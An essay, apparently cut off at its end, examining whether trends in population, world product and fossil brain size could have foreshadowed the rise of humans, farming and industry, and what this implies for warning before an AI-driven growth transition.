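# Which metrics foreshadow major transitions in intelligence and economic history

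## What it means for a trend to foreshadow a transition

The growth of brains, populations or economies on Earth seems to have kept a steady pace for very long periods. A few times, it became much faster and stayed that way. Such a lasting change is a transition, and a trend foreshadows a transition if someone watching the trend could have seen it coming.

The economist Robin Hanson counts perhaps four transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts from his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reprints the list and Hanson's remark that the faster modes of growth appeared "with little warning". The speeds in the table below come from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*.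 World product is humanity's estimated total economic output in a year.

| Transition | Rough date | What grew afterwards | Time it took to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | Size of the largest animal brains | About 34 million years |
| Humans | 2 million years ago | Human population | About 230,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | Population and world product | About 900 years |
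| Industry | 200 years ago | World product | About 15 years |

The older entries near the top of the list are less reliable, and Hanson calls them speculative. Yudkowsky thinks it is the wrong list because farming sets too low a standard. The quantity in the third column also changes down the list. Hanson concedes that growth in brain size is not directly comparable with the rest, because it is not obviously growth in world product. A plot of the largest brain size on Earth over 550 million years would have shown a fairly clean line with about 16 doublings, but the next transition appeared in a different quantity, the population of one lineage of apes.

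An observer two million years ago who could measure anything would have found, by Hanson's figures, that the mass of the largest animal had been doubling about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body size about every 50 million. Both rose steadily, and nothing in the shape of either trend marks it as the one to watch. An observer in 1700 had even more to choose from, including population, wages, grain yields, shipping and the number of scientific journals. It is much easier to find a metric in hindsight that was already rising than to establish whether anyone at the time had a reason to pick it.

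People who forecast AI took up the question because they expect AI to cause a transition. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* opens with the history of economic growth because, as Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, past radical speed-ups in growth make a further one from AI more plausible. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson naming an economy dominated by AI as the most likely cause of the next transition, though in *Foom Debate, Again* he says that past transitions supply a "useful if weak" starting estimate.

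The practical concern is how much notice people will have. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if AI's effects on the world build up gradually, people can test weaker systems first and governments have time to respond. If the effects arrive all at once, every precaution has to be ready beforehand. The essay reports Yudkowsky's view that progress may look gradual in retrospect "when you know what metric to graph it on" and still take everybody by surprise.

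### Steady growth and accelerating growth

A growth mode is a long period in which some quantity grows exponentially, at a roughly constant percentage rate. The speed of this growth is easiest to express as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. For example, an economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 4.7% a year and is eight times as large after 45 years. In the farming era, the doubling time was 900 years, which is under 0.08% a year. At that rate, the economy would have grown by only about 5.5% over a seventy-year lifetime, and one bad harvest could have obscured the increase.

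In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to size, so each time the quantity doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. The formula is N(t) = C / (t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Suppose a population of 100 takes 800 years to double, then 400, then 200, then 100. The intervals add up to 1,600 years however many of them there are, and in year 1,600 the formula gives an infinite population. Next to it, an exponential curve with the same first doubling looks tame:

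| Year | Exponential, doubling every 800 years | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 800 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,200 | 283 | 400 |
| 1,400 | 336 | 800 |
| 1,500 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 400 | Infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve has to fail before its end date. The most famous example is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which found that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not believe this would happen and used the equation to get attention. Population growth has since slowed, and Hanson notes that later models of this kind correct for the slowdown.

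The choice between the two shapes affects how much warning was available. Within an exponential mode the growth rate is constant, so the curve alone gives no clue to when the mode will end. On a hyperbolic curve the growth rate keeps rising, so anyone with good enough records could see signs of a coming change. Hanson fitted both shapes to world product and preferred a sequence of exponentials, so his "little warning" partly results from the curve he chose.

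If Hanson is right, waiting for the total to change is a poor strategy. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, points out that each transition took much less time than the economy had been taking to double. The switch to farming took a few millennia, when the doubling time had been about 250,000 years, and the switch to industry took a few centuries, when it had been 900 years. He estimates that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, adjusted for the faster pace of growth, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations.

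### Three ways a metric can give warning

A quantity may foreshadow a transition by reaching a threshold while still growing at its usual rate. Some economic models assume that a faster growth mode is impossible until the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant that Hanson describes, a larger economy has more chances to discover the new mode by accident, so the transition again comes at roughly a particular size. An observer who believed either model should watch the level and would not need to see growth accelerate.

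The observer also has to know where the threshold lies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal about a benchmark improvement, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, it transforms society. The essay also gives a biological example. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase produced an animal that took over the planet. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who had already watched this process on a few other planets could have used smooth trends to predict the jumps, but nobody has made such observations.

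A metric can also give warning if its growth rate starts to rise before the new mode is fully under way. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* makes such a prediction about the past. His model implies that growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until it reached nearly the full farming rate about 5,000 years ago, much as it accelerated between 1600 and 1900. If so, accurate population counts from 20,000 years ago would have shown growth already above the old foraging rate, long before anybody farmed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual change than Yudkowsky, relies on the same kind of signal for AI. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

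Growth rates are a noisier guide than levels, though. The historical estimates departed from Hanson's fitted curve mainly in swings that lasted roughly 500 to 1,500 years. A few centuries of faster growth could therefore be the start of a transition or the upward half of a swing, and an observer living through them would have struggled to tell which.

The remaining possibility is that a small part of the total is already growing at the new speed while the total still grows slowly. Suppose an economy of size 1,000 has a new sector of size 1 that doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900 years. At first, the whole economy grows by about 0.08% a year. After 75 years, the new sector is at 32, about 3% of the total, and overall growth is still only 0.2%. After 150 years, the sector is at 1,024, nearly half of the total, and overall growth is about 2.3%. Somebody tracking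 the new sector could have seen its 15-year doubling time from the start, even though overall growth stayed very low for the first 75 years.

Hanson suggests looking for past cases where a fast-growing part of the economy foreshadowed a transition, and he proposes science as the case for industry. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. He says this supports the idea "only weakly", which seems right. As he also points out, many things grow much faster than the economy for a while, and nearly all of them slow down as its size limits them. Fast growth in one part of the economy is a useful warning only if there is some reason to think that part will not slow down too.

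### Four tests for a proposed metric

A leading indicator is a quantity whose trend changes before the transition shows in the total. Many quantities look like leading indicators in hindsight, so a candidate should have to pass four tests.

To foreshadow a transition, a metric has to move before it, and whether it did depends on how the transition is dated. Two of Hanson's models have industry coming to dominate world product in 1903 and 2020 respectively, and almost any series from the eighteenth century "leads" dates like those. The fair comparison is with the time when the growth of world product visibly changed. A metric that started to rise only then is part of the transition rather than an early sign of it.

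The metric must also be one that someone could have chosen without hindsight. Grace asked her reading group whether anyone who didn't know how things turned out would have expected agriculture to be "a bigger deal than almost anything else." She added that a person who thought language was the key to human success might have expected a great deal from the printing press. One participant replied that the question was impossible to answer because nobody can set aside what they know of history, and proposed asking instead what people expected of each technology when it appeared. That question can be answered, though it takes a lot of work. A related method, the backtest, checks what a forecasting rule would have predicted from only the data available before a past event. This helps, but the person who designs the rule still knows what happened next.

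Some transitions may not have been foreshadowed by any metric. Yudkowsky argues in Hanson and Yudkowsky that no extrapolation of earlier trends could have predicted the first replicator, the first chemical system to make copies of itself. He thinks only a detailed model of causes would have predicted it, and he does not claim that he would have managed to build one himself.

A metric that rose before farming and before industry is of little use if it also gave thirty false alarms, rising when no transition followed. Hanson lists fire, writing, computers and plastics among the great innovations that did not change the basic rate of growth. Grace makes the same point about causes, arguing that a good explanation has to fit the many times when no transition happened as well as the couple of times when one did. The small number of transitions also makes lucky matches likely. Suppose each of 1,000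 unrelated measures had a one-in-ten chance of rising before any given transition. On average, one of them would rise before all three of humans, farming and industry by luck alone, and a historian would be tempted to single it out.

Finally, people at the time must have been able to measure the trend. This rules out even world product, for which direct estimates reach back only a century or two. The economic historian Brad DeLong worked out the older figures from population estimates, using the fact that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson's version of the series covers two million years with 54 points, only two of which fall before 10,000 BC. Better record-keeping would not have helped the earliest humans much, because a population of 10,000 that doubles every 230,000 years gains about one person every 33 years. Scientific journals do better on this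 test, since a patient reader in 1750 could have counted them, although the figures Hanson uses come from Derek de Solla Price, who published them in 1963.

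## Models fitted to population and economic output

Every model of long-run growth relies on reconstructed figures, and most of the models use the same ones. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (DeLong, 1998) estimates world product by multiplying the population at each date by a guess at output per person. Both the population and output figures are less certain than they look when plotted as a smooth line.

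### Estimating the output of the ancient world

DeLong took his population figures from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer used a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey for the three earliest dates, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 BC to 1900, and mainly United Nations statistics from 1920 onwards. The atlas relies on Roman and Chinese censuses and similar records for the period after 200 BC, and on archaeology and anthropology for anything older.

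Other authors give similar totals, but DeLong warns that this agreement does not mean that the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same." Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that later authors mostly copied or adjusted earlier estimates. Even Angus Maddison, whose historical output figures most economists use, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

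For output per person, DeLong started from Maddison's figures, which at the time went back only to 1820. He found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when people were richer. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumed the same relationship held in earlier periods and used it to estimate output per person from population growth. This follows the Malthusian idea that people living close to subsistence use any surplus to raise more children.

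Before 1820, DeLong's output series is the population series in another form, so it contains no independent economic evidence. If both series accelerate before industrialization, that is a single finding. Roodman compared DeLong's method with the estimates for earlier periods that Maddison published later. Between the years 1 and 1000, DeLong's method shows output per person rising from $404 to $494, while Maddison's estimates show it falling from $467 to $453.

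DeLong also adjusted for new goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he added a further fourfold increase to output per person since then. In his tables, this adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to annual growth from 1800 and nothing before. World product grew about 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it. Roodman objects that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. The adjustment is a problem for anyone looking for signs of a transition, because it puts a break at 1800 into the data before any model is fitted.

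Hanson used the adjusted series. For most of history, better ways of producing food mainly led to more people, so population was a fair measure of what humans could do. But in the last century or so wealth has grown much faster than population, which is why Hanson preferred output. In a plain-language account for his employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman writes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and that the rate has since halved, while world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. Judged by population alone, the industrial growth mode would seem to be slowing down.

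For the distant past, Hanson replaced Deevey's numbers with what he considered better ones: 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. From the earlier figure to the atlas's 4 million people in 10,000 BC, population grew 400-fold, or 8.6 doublings in just under two million years. The 230,000-year doubling time of the hunting mode is based almost entirely on this increase. The middle figure seems to confirm that growth was steady, since it falls almost exactly on the line between the other two.

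The middle figure, half a million, is probably a mistake. It comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, and Roodman found that it does not follow from the paper's own inputs. A density of 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres gives about 9.7 million people. When Roodman wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained an error. If the larger number were right, the world would have held more than twice as many people 750,000 years ago as on the eve of farming, and there would be no steady hunting mode. The figure of 10,000 is also doubtful, because it comes from genetic evidence about how many people left descendants, not how many were alive. Deevey's figures imply a similar doubling time of about 200,000 years, but Hanson had rejected them as "forty year old speculations."

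### Hanson's sequence of modes

Hanson's simplest model adds together several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate:

W(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + c₃ × 2^(t/T₃) + c₄ × 2^(t/T₄)

Here W is world product, each T is a doubling time and each c is a starting size. The slowest term begins as the largest, and each faster one adds little to the total until it nears the size of the others and overtakes them. Roodman points out that, taken literally, this means the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. Projected backwards, Hanson's industrial term is about 0.05% of world product in 1700, and before about 1400 it is less than the subsistence income of a single person.

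The sum needed four terms to fit well, and one of them is awkward. Between farming and industry, the best fit includes a mode that doubles every 58 years and takes over in 1730, which corresponds to nothing in particular. Hanson suspected that it was there only because the shift to industry was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

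C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how abrupt the changeover is. If a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, C is close to whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy switches almost at once. As a approaches zero, the changeover slows without limit. The combined economy grows at a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. When a is small, that weight barely moves even if y grows enormously relative to x.

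| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Overtakes, sum | Doubling time, CES | Overtakes, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | Start of the data | 224,000 years | Start of the data |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | None | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted power was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. In the farming transition, the weight on the new mode rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or less than three doublings at the farming rate. The same change takes about 430 years for industry, or nearly seventy doublings at the industrial rate. Hanson thinks this difference makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so one way of life replaced the other, while better farming released workers for industry and industry supplied better tools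 to farms.

In the CES model, the industrial mode only catches up with the old one in 2020, so much of the modern non-farming economy must, oddly, count as part of the old mode. The curve is also still approaching the 6.3-year doubling time, a rate the world economy has never reached.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of exponentials and 1.7% for the CES model, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The comparison favors his models because both have eight adjustable parameters (the CES model replaces one term's size and rate with two powers), while a simple hyperbola has two or three. With only 54 data points, most of them from the same few sources, extra parameters greatly reduce the error.

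### The backtest from 1900

Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the following century with DeLong's figures.

| | Forecast growth, 1900 to 2000 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 35-fold | 37-fold |
| CES model | 22-fold | 37-fold |

The sum of exponentials came very close. The CES model did badly, mainly because it placed the transition in about 2060, forty years later than it did when fitted to all the data. But its estimate of the new doubling time was 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concludes that growth rates are easier to forecast than dates.

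That is true within the CES model. Across models, it is much less clear. The two fits disagree about the doubling time of industry by more than a factor of two, and nothing in the pre-1900 data told Hanson which to believe. He prefers the CES version, which did worse in the test. The actual growth is also partly a product of DeLong's new-goods adjustment, without which world product grew about 19-fold over the century. (The models would of course have made different forecasts if Hanson had fitted them to the unadjusted series.)

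Both models' forecasts for 2000 to 2019 were too high, though the plain sum's was again closer. The CES model's parameters imply that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold, and the plain sum's 15-year doubling time implies 2.4-fold. By Roodman's figures, it grew 2-fold, or about 2.3-fold after adding an allowance for new goods at DeLong's rate.

More importantly, 1900 is a late cutoff for testing whether a model can foreshadow a transition. Railways and steamships were widespread by then, and growth had visibly risen, so the backtest shows only that a model can extrapolate a transition already in progress. To show that it could have predicted one, Hanson would have had to stop the data in 1700 or earlier, before the new growth mode had much effect on total output.

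Hanson's forecasts of the next mode varied even more. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson expected a new doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000, the CES model gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the sum of exponentials gave about eighteen days to four years. In the abstract of a later revision, Hanson wrote "days, not years." The CES model's dates for the transition included 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. The dates depend on whether one assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of the whole economy or of its own term, and on which earlier mode one uses as the guide. With only two or three past transitions to learn from, the dates probably could not have been any better.

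### The case for a single accelerating curve

The rival reading is that there was only ever one process, and that it speeds up as it grows. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues started from the fact that animals in a crowded environment usually compete, which slows their growth. They suggested that humans might be different because they communicate. A larger population can form a more effective coalition against nature, so it may grow faster. They wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is population and a₀ and k are constants, which leads to

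N = K / τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite. Fitting this to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ gave k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and an end date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7%.

With k so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before the predicted date. In 1927, with a century to go, the next doubling should have taken 50 years. Kremer's and DeLong's tables show population growing from 1.99 billion in 1930 to 4.08 billion in 1975. The curve fit well for some decades after publication. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was slightly ahead of schedule in 1994, but it fell behind soon afterwards. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the actual population was a little over six billion. The predicted date, 13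 November 2026, has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that, with their equation and the population evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, an observer in 800 could have foreseen the outline of modern growth a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. But Kremer's table suggests that Charlemagne would have had no reason to choose that equation. Population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC. Over the next thousand years it never grew by more than 0.07% a year between consecutive dates in the table, even though the world had more than twice as many people by 800 as in 500 BC.

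Von Foerster and colleagues were electrical engineers, and their explanation did not go much beyond the remark about communication. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism. In his model, output Y depends on technology A and population p, with the amount of land fixed:

Y = A × p^α

Because α is less than 1, each additional person adds less than the last, and output per person falls as population rises. People have more children when output per person is above subsistence and fewer when it is below, so population settles at the level that the current technology can support. Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that an invention can be used by everybody at no extra cost. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and technology grows at a rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two halves together gives

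growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

This is a hyperbola. Kremer tested it on data back to one million BC and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth. He also estimated the exponent on p instead of assuming that it was 1, and got 1.03 with data up to 1980 and 1.22 with data up to 1960. Finally, he compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and so presumably larger initial populations, had faster technological change, as his model predicts.

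The main weakness of the regressions is that they reject a hypothesis hardly anybody believes, that population grew at a constant rate. If the growth rate had made a few sudden jumps, growth would also be higher at higher population levels. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full sample, but he found one when he left out the data after 1960.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

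Roodman noticed a further problem in this literature. Most models fit a smooth curve and treat plagues and wars as errors around it, as though the world returned to the curve afterwards. In reality, a plague that kills a third of Europe changes the starting point for everything that follows. He therefore built the shocks into the growth process itself. Without them, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ

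where Y is world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a constant drift, which comes out negative and represents decay. The important number is B. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. Kremer's simple model corresponds to B = 1. The full version adds a random push at every instant:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

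The term dW is a tiny random step, and σ sets the size of the steps. The model therefore describes a range of possible histories, including some in which the wheel arrives a thousand years earlier than it did.

Fitting the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019 gives B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of the economy raises the growth component by a little under half. The model's projection from 2019 world product has a median date of 2047 for infinite output, and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ of never reaching it. Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, but he takes the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could collapse as well as accelerate.

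When Roodman raised or lowered the ancient figures in line with their estimated uncertainty, which reaches 100% in 10,000 BC, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The results depended far more on where the data began. In the fitted model, an eventual explosion was nearly certain from the outset if the series begins in 10,000 BC, but humanity had a 97.8% chance of never taking off if it begins in one million BC. Roodman prefers the shorter series, partly because the arrival of language may have changed how growth worked. That is reasonable, but it means that the single-curve account also needs at least one break.

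Roodman also ran a test that Hanson's backtest left out. Using only the data up to 1700, he generated thousands of possible paths for world output and checked where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. He repeated the test for later dates, each time using all the earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, while the percentiles since 1990 have been consistently low. If the model were right, the percentiles should be spread evenly. In his account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past. This is probably the most useful result on world product as a warning sign, since it comes from somebody whose model favours continuous acceleration. An observer in 1700 with his equation and data would have expected faster growth, but would have given only about a 5% chance to an economy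 as large as the actual one in 1820.

The version of the paper Roodman posted in May 2026 still uses data only through 2019. The smooth form of its model has world output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2019. Output has not grown at close to that rate so far.

### How much warning each curve gives

In practice, the two readings differ in the doubling time an observer would have seen at each date. The figures below follow from the fitted parameters of Hanson's CES model and of Roodman's curve without its random shocks or decay.

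| Year | Doubling time, Hanson's CES model | Doubling time, Roodman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | 940 years | 1,900 years |
| 1 | 910 years | 780 years |
| 1000 | 905 years | 400 years |
| 1500 | 540 years | 210 years |
| 1700 | 150 years | 130 years |
| 1800 | 62 years | 94 years |
| 1900 | 27 years | 56 years |

On Roodman's curve, someone in the year 1000 with a thousand years of records would have seen the doubling time halve and could have roughly projected its future path. On Hanson's curve, the doubling time almost doesn't change during four thousand years of farming, so the same records would show no trend to extrapolate.

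The contrast is slightly weaker than it first appears, because industry arrives so gradually in Hanson's model that growth is already well above the farming rate in 1500, some 250 years before the first factories. This acceleration would have been hard to spot. The model's doubling time in 1500 is 540 years, or growth of about 0.13% a year, which is no faster than growth in Kremer's figures for the first millennium BC. That earlier burst faded, so an observer in 1500 would have had good reason to expect this one to fade too.

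Accelerating growth does not guarantee a warning either. Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all feed one another. When he started everything except population at 0.03117, the economy stayed nearly flat for thousands of years, then grew explosively around 1800. When he started from 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, it sank into permanent poverty. He found no way to predict whether or when such a system would take off without running it. A real observer, whose population estimates could be wrong by half, could not have told the two economies apart.

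### The dispute over the data

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for premodern growth, including several archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not used before. His summary, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports "very little empirical support" for the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Growth certainly increased around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend, and thought a one-off change fitted the evidence at least as well.

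He considered most of the ancient data close to worthless. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. If anything, the better-grounded datasets were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data, and that it probably overstates how much innovation contributed to pre-industrial growth.

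Kremer anticipated part of this, pointing out that random errors in the population figures should have hidden the pattern he found. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth over the next period will look too high, so small populations will seem to grow fast, which is the opposite of what his theory predicts. On the question of bias, McEvedy and Jones seem to have thought of history as a series of jumps and plateaus, so any guesses they made should have favoured jumps. These are good answers to the charge that the data are noisy, but they are less convincing if a long stretch of the table is one person's guess, because the errors in it would not be random.

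Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Strict proportionality means B = 1, but any B above zero gives accelerating growth and a curve that reaches infinity, and Roodman estimated B at 0.55. He also complained that few people in the debate specify what sort of random variation their model allows, and that almost any curve can be said to fit if they don't. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as his own results for the nineteenth century suggest, but he argued that Hanson's episodes lead to forecasts at least as extreme as his own.

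Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's summary, defended the single curve on different grounds. A model with three separate exponentials has more parameters, so it should be preferred only if it fits much better. He thinks the three-exponential model fits terribly after 1500, the only period for which both sides trust the data. He also suspects that people take separate revolutions seriously mainly because they are part of historical folklore, which is no more reliable than the population figures Garfinkel rejects.

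He did concede the period from 1 to 1500, where he thought a plausible error in the population estimate for the year 1 would undo the evidence of acceleration. In Kremer's table, which has 170 million people in the year 1, population doubles about every 1,850 years from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and every 1,100 years from then until 1500. Raising the year 1 figure by half, to 255 million, is enough to turn the acceleration into a slowdown, with doubling times of about 1,700 years before the year 1 and 2,000 years after.

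## Brain size in the fossil record

Hanson's series for world product starts two million years ago, too late to show what led up to humans, so he turned to fossil skulls. *Exponential Evolution* (1983), by Dale Russell, a palaeontologist at the National Museums of Canada, gave him two trends covering about 550 million years: the weight of the largest animal, and brain size relative to body size. Russell took many of his measurements from Harry Jerison, an American psychologist who estimated the brain sizes of extinct animals.

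### How Russell drew the trend

Brains rarely fossilise, but skulls do, and the volume of the cavity inside gives an estimate of brain size. The estimate runs a little high. In primates, as Dunbar (2026) notes in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, the cavity is typically 5–10% larger than the brain. To compare animals of different sizes, Jerison used the formula

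E = k × P^(2/3)

where E is brain weight, P is body weight and k is relative brain size. An animal eight times as heavy as another needs a brain only four times as large to have the same k. Biologists call this kind of scaling between two body measures allometry. Dividing an animal's actual brain size by the size expected for its weight gives its encephalization quotient (EQ), which ranks species in the same order as k. Russell treated a species with twice the k as twice as intelligent, which is an assumption and not something fossils can confirm.

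In an early version of his analysis, from around 1980, Russell gave worms and insects a value of 1 and looked for the highest value known at later dates. The resulting trend has fifteen points. After worms and insects, the highest values belong to early jawed fishes, then a mammal-like reptile, an early mammal, a small dinosaur and finally a series of primates ending in humans.

The astronomer Frank Drake, who was looking for reasons to expect intelligent life on other planets, welcomed the result. Drake (1981) wrote in *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth* that relative brain size had risen "at a remarkably uniform, steady rate" for at least half a billion years. The growth rates in Russell's early table are much less uniform. The last column below gives the doubling time implied by each pair of neighbouring rows.

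| Animal | Millions of years ago | Relative brain size (worms = 1) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms and insects | 700 | 1 | |
| *Rooneya*, an early primate | 35 | 40 | 125 million years |
| *Australopithecus* | 5 | 136 | 17 million years |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 | 177 | 7 million years |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.5 | 245 | 1.7 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.25 | 354 | 2.4 million years |

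Russell seems to have plotted both brain size and time before the present on logarithmic scales. On such a plot, growth that keeps speeding up towards the present can look like a straight line.

Russell noticed one break, about 230 million years ago, where his examples change from sea animals to land animals. He calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, some animal would have reached a human level 60 million years ago. In a rough backtest, then, an observer 230 million years ago with perfect measurements would have expected something like humans around the time the dinosaurs disappeared. Russell also extended the later curve forward and projected that the human brain would be about three times its present volume in 900,000 years.

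The mailing-list post *Re: Fermi's Paradox, again* quotes a narrower claim from an earlier paper by Hanson, that relative brain size rose "somewhat steadily" in mammals and birds after the mass extinction 65 million years ago. Those 65 million years are only about an eighth of the period that the 34-million-year doubling time is supposed to cover.

Another problem is that both trends follow record-holders. In another post, *Re: Stephen Jay Gould and Progress*, Hanson says that his measure is "literally" the maximum, and that a reversal lasting less than 100 million years "is nothing" on this scale. A trend that can reverse for tens of millions of years is a poor guide to an event that took two million years, though it may be a sensible way to describe the history of life.

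The maximum relative brain size can also rise simply because there are more species, even if the typical animal's doesn't change. If relative brain sizes follow a bell curve, the highest of 10 species will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. *Children of time* offers a similar explanation for the late arrival of human-like intelligence, in which life diversified exponentially and the range of abilities widened as a result.

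The record from isolated continents fits this reading better than it fits a general drive towards larger brains. Jerison found little increase in relative brain size among the native land mammals of South America and Australia during their long isolation. The link post *On the unlikelihood of intelligent life* quotes a broader claim that life on half a dozen separated lands evolved independently for 10 to 100 million years without producing anything more human-like than it started with. An observer on most of these landmasses would have had no trend to extrapolate.

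### The arithmetic behind the 34-million-year figure

Hanson inferred the growth rate of brain size from two trends he took from Russell, one in body weight (P) and one in the k of Jerison's formula. Rearranged, the formula gives brain size as k × P^(2/3), so the growth rate of brain size is the growth rate of k plus two-thirds of the growth rate of body weight.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Doublings per million years |
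|---|---|---|
| Body weight, P | 70 million years | 0.0143 |
| P^(2/3) | 105 million years | 0.0095 |
| Relative brain size, k | 50 million years | 0.0200 |
| Brain size, k × P^(2/3) | 34 million years | 0.0295 |

At 0.0295 doublings per million years, the size of the largest brain would double about 16 times over 550 million years, a roughly 77,000-fold increase.

The multiplication only works if the same animal holds the records for both body size and relative brain size, but today blue whales hold the first and humans the second. A blue whale of 100 tonnes weighs about 1,500 times as much as a person. With a human's relative brain size, its brain would weigh about 180 kg. The largest brains today, those of sperm whales, weigh around 8 kg, a difference of between four and five doublings. If Russell's 1983 series ended with humans, as his earlier table did, and if some early animal came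 close to holding both records, then the largest actual brain doubled about 12 times rather than 16, and the doubling time would be closer to 47 million years than 34 million.

Later studies of mammals also found evidence against a fixed power of two-thirds. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Jeroen Smaers and colleagues, 2021) found that the relation between brain and body size shifted at several major points in mammalian evolution, often mainly because body size had changed. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and Robert Barton, 2024) found that the relation is curved, so extra body weight brings less extra brain among large mammals than among small ones. A straight-line formula therefore underestimates the relative brain size of very large mammals.

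Relative brain size can rise without any growth in brains if bodies shrink. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* attributes the final burst in human relative brain size, over the last 100,000 years, largely to smaller bodies. Dunbar calls the encephalization quotient (EQ) potentially "seriously misleading", particularly for large-bodied species, in which brain and body size seem to have changed independently.

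### Whether the trend pointed to humans

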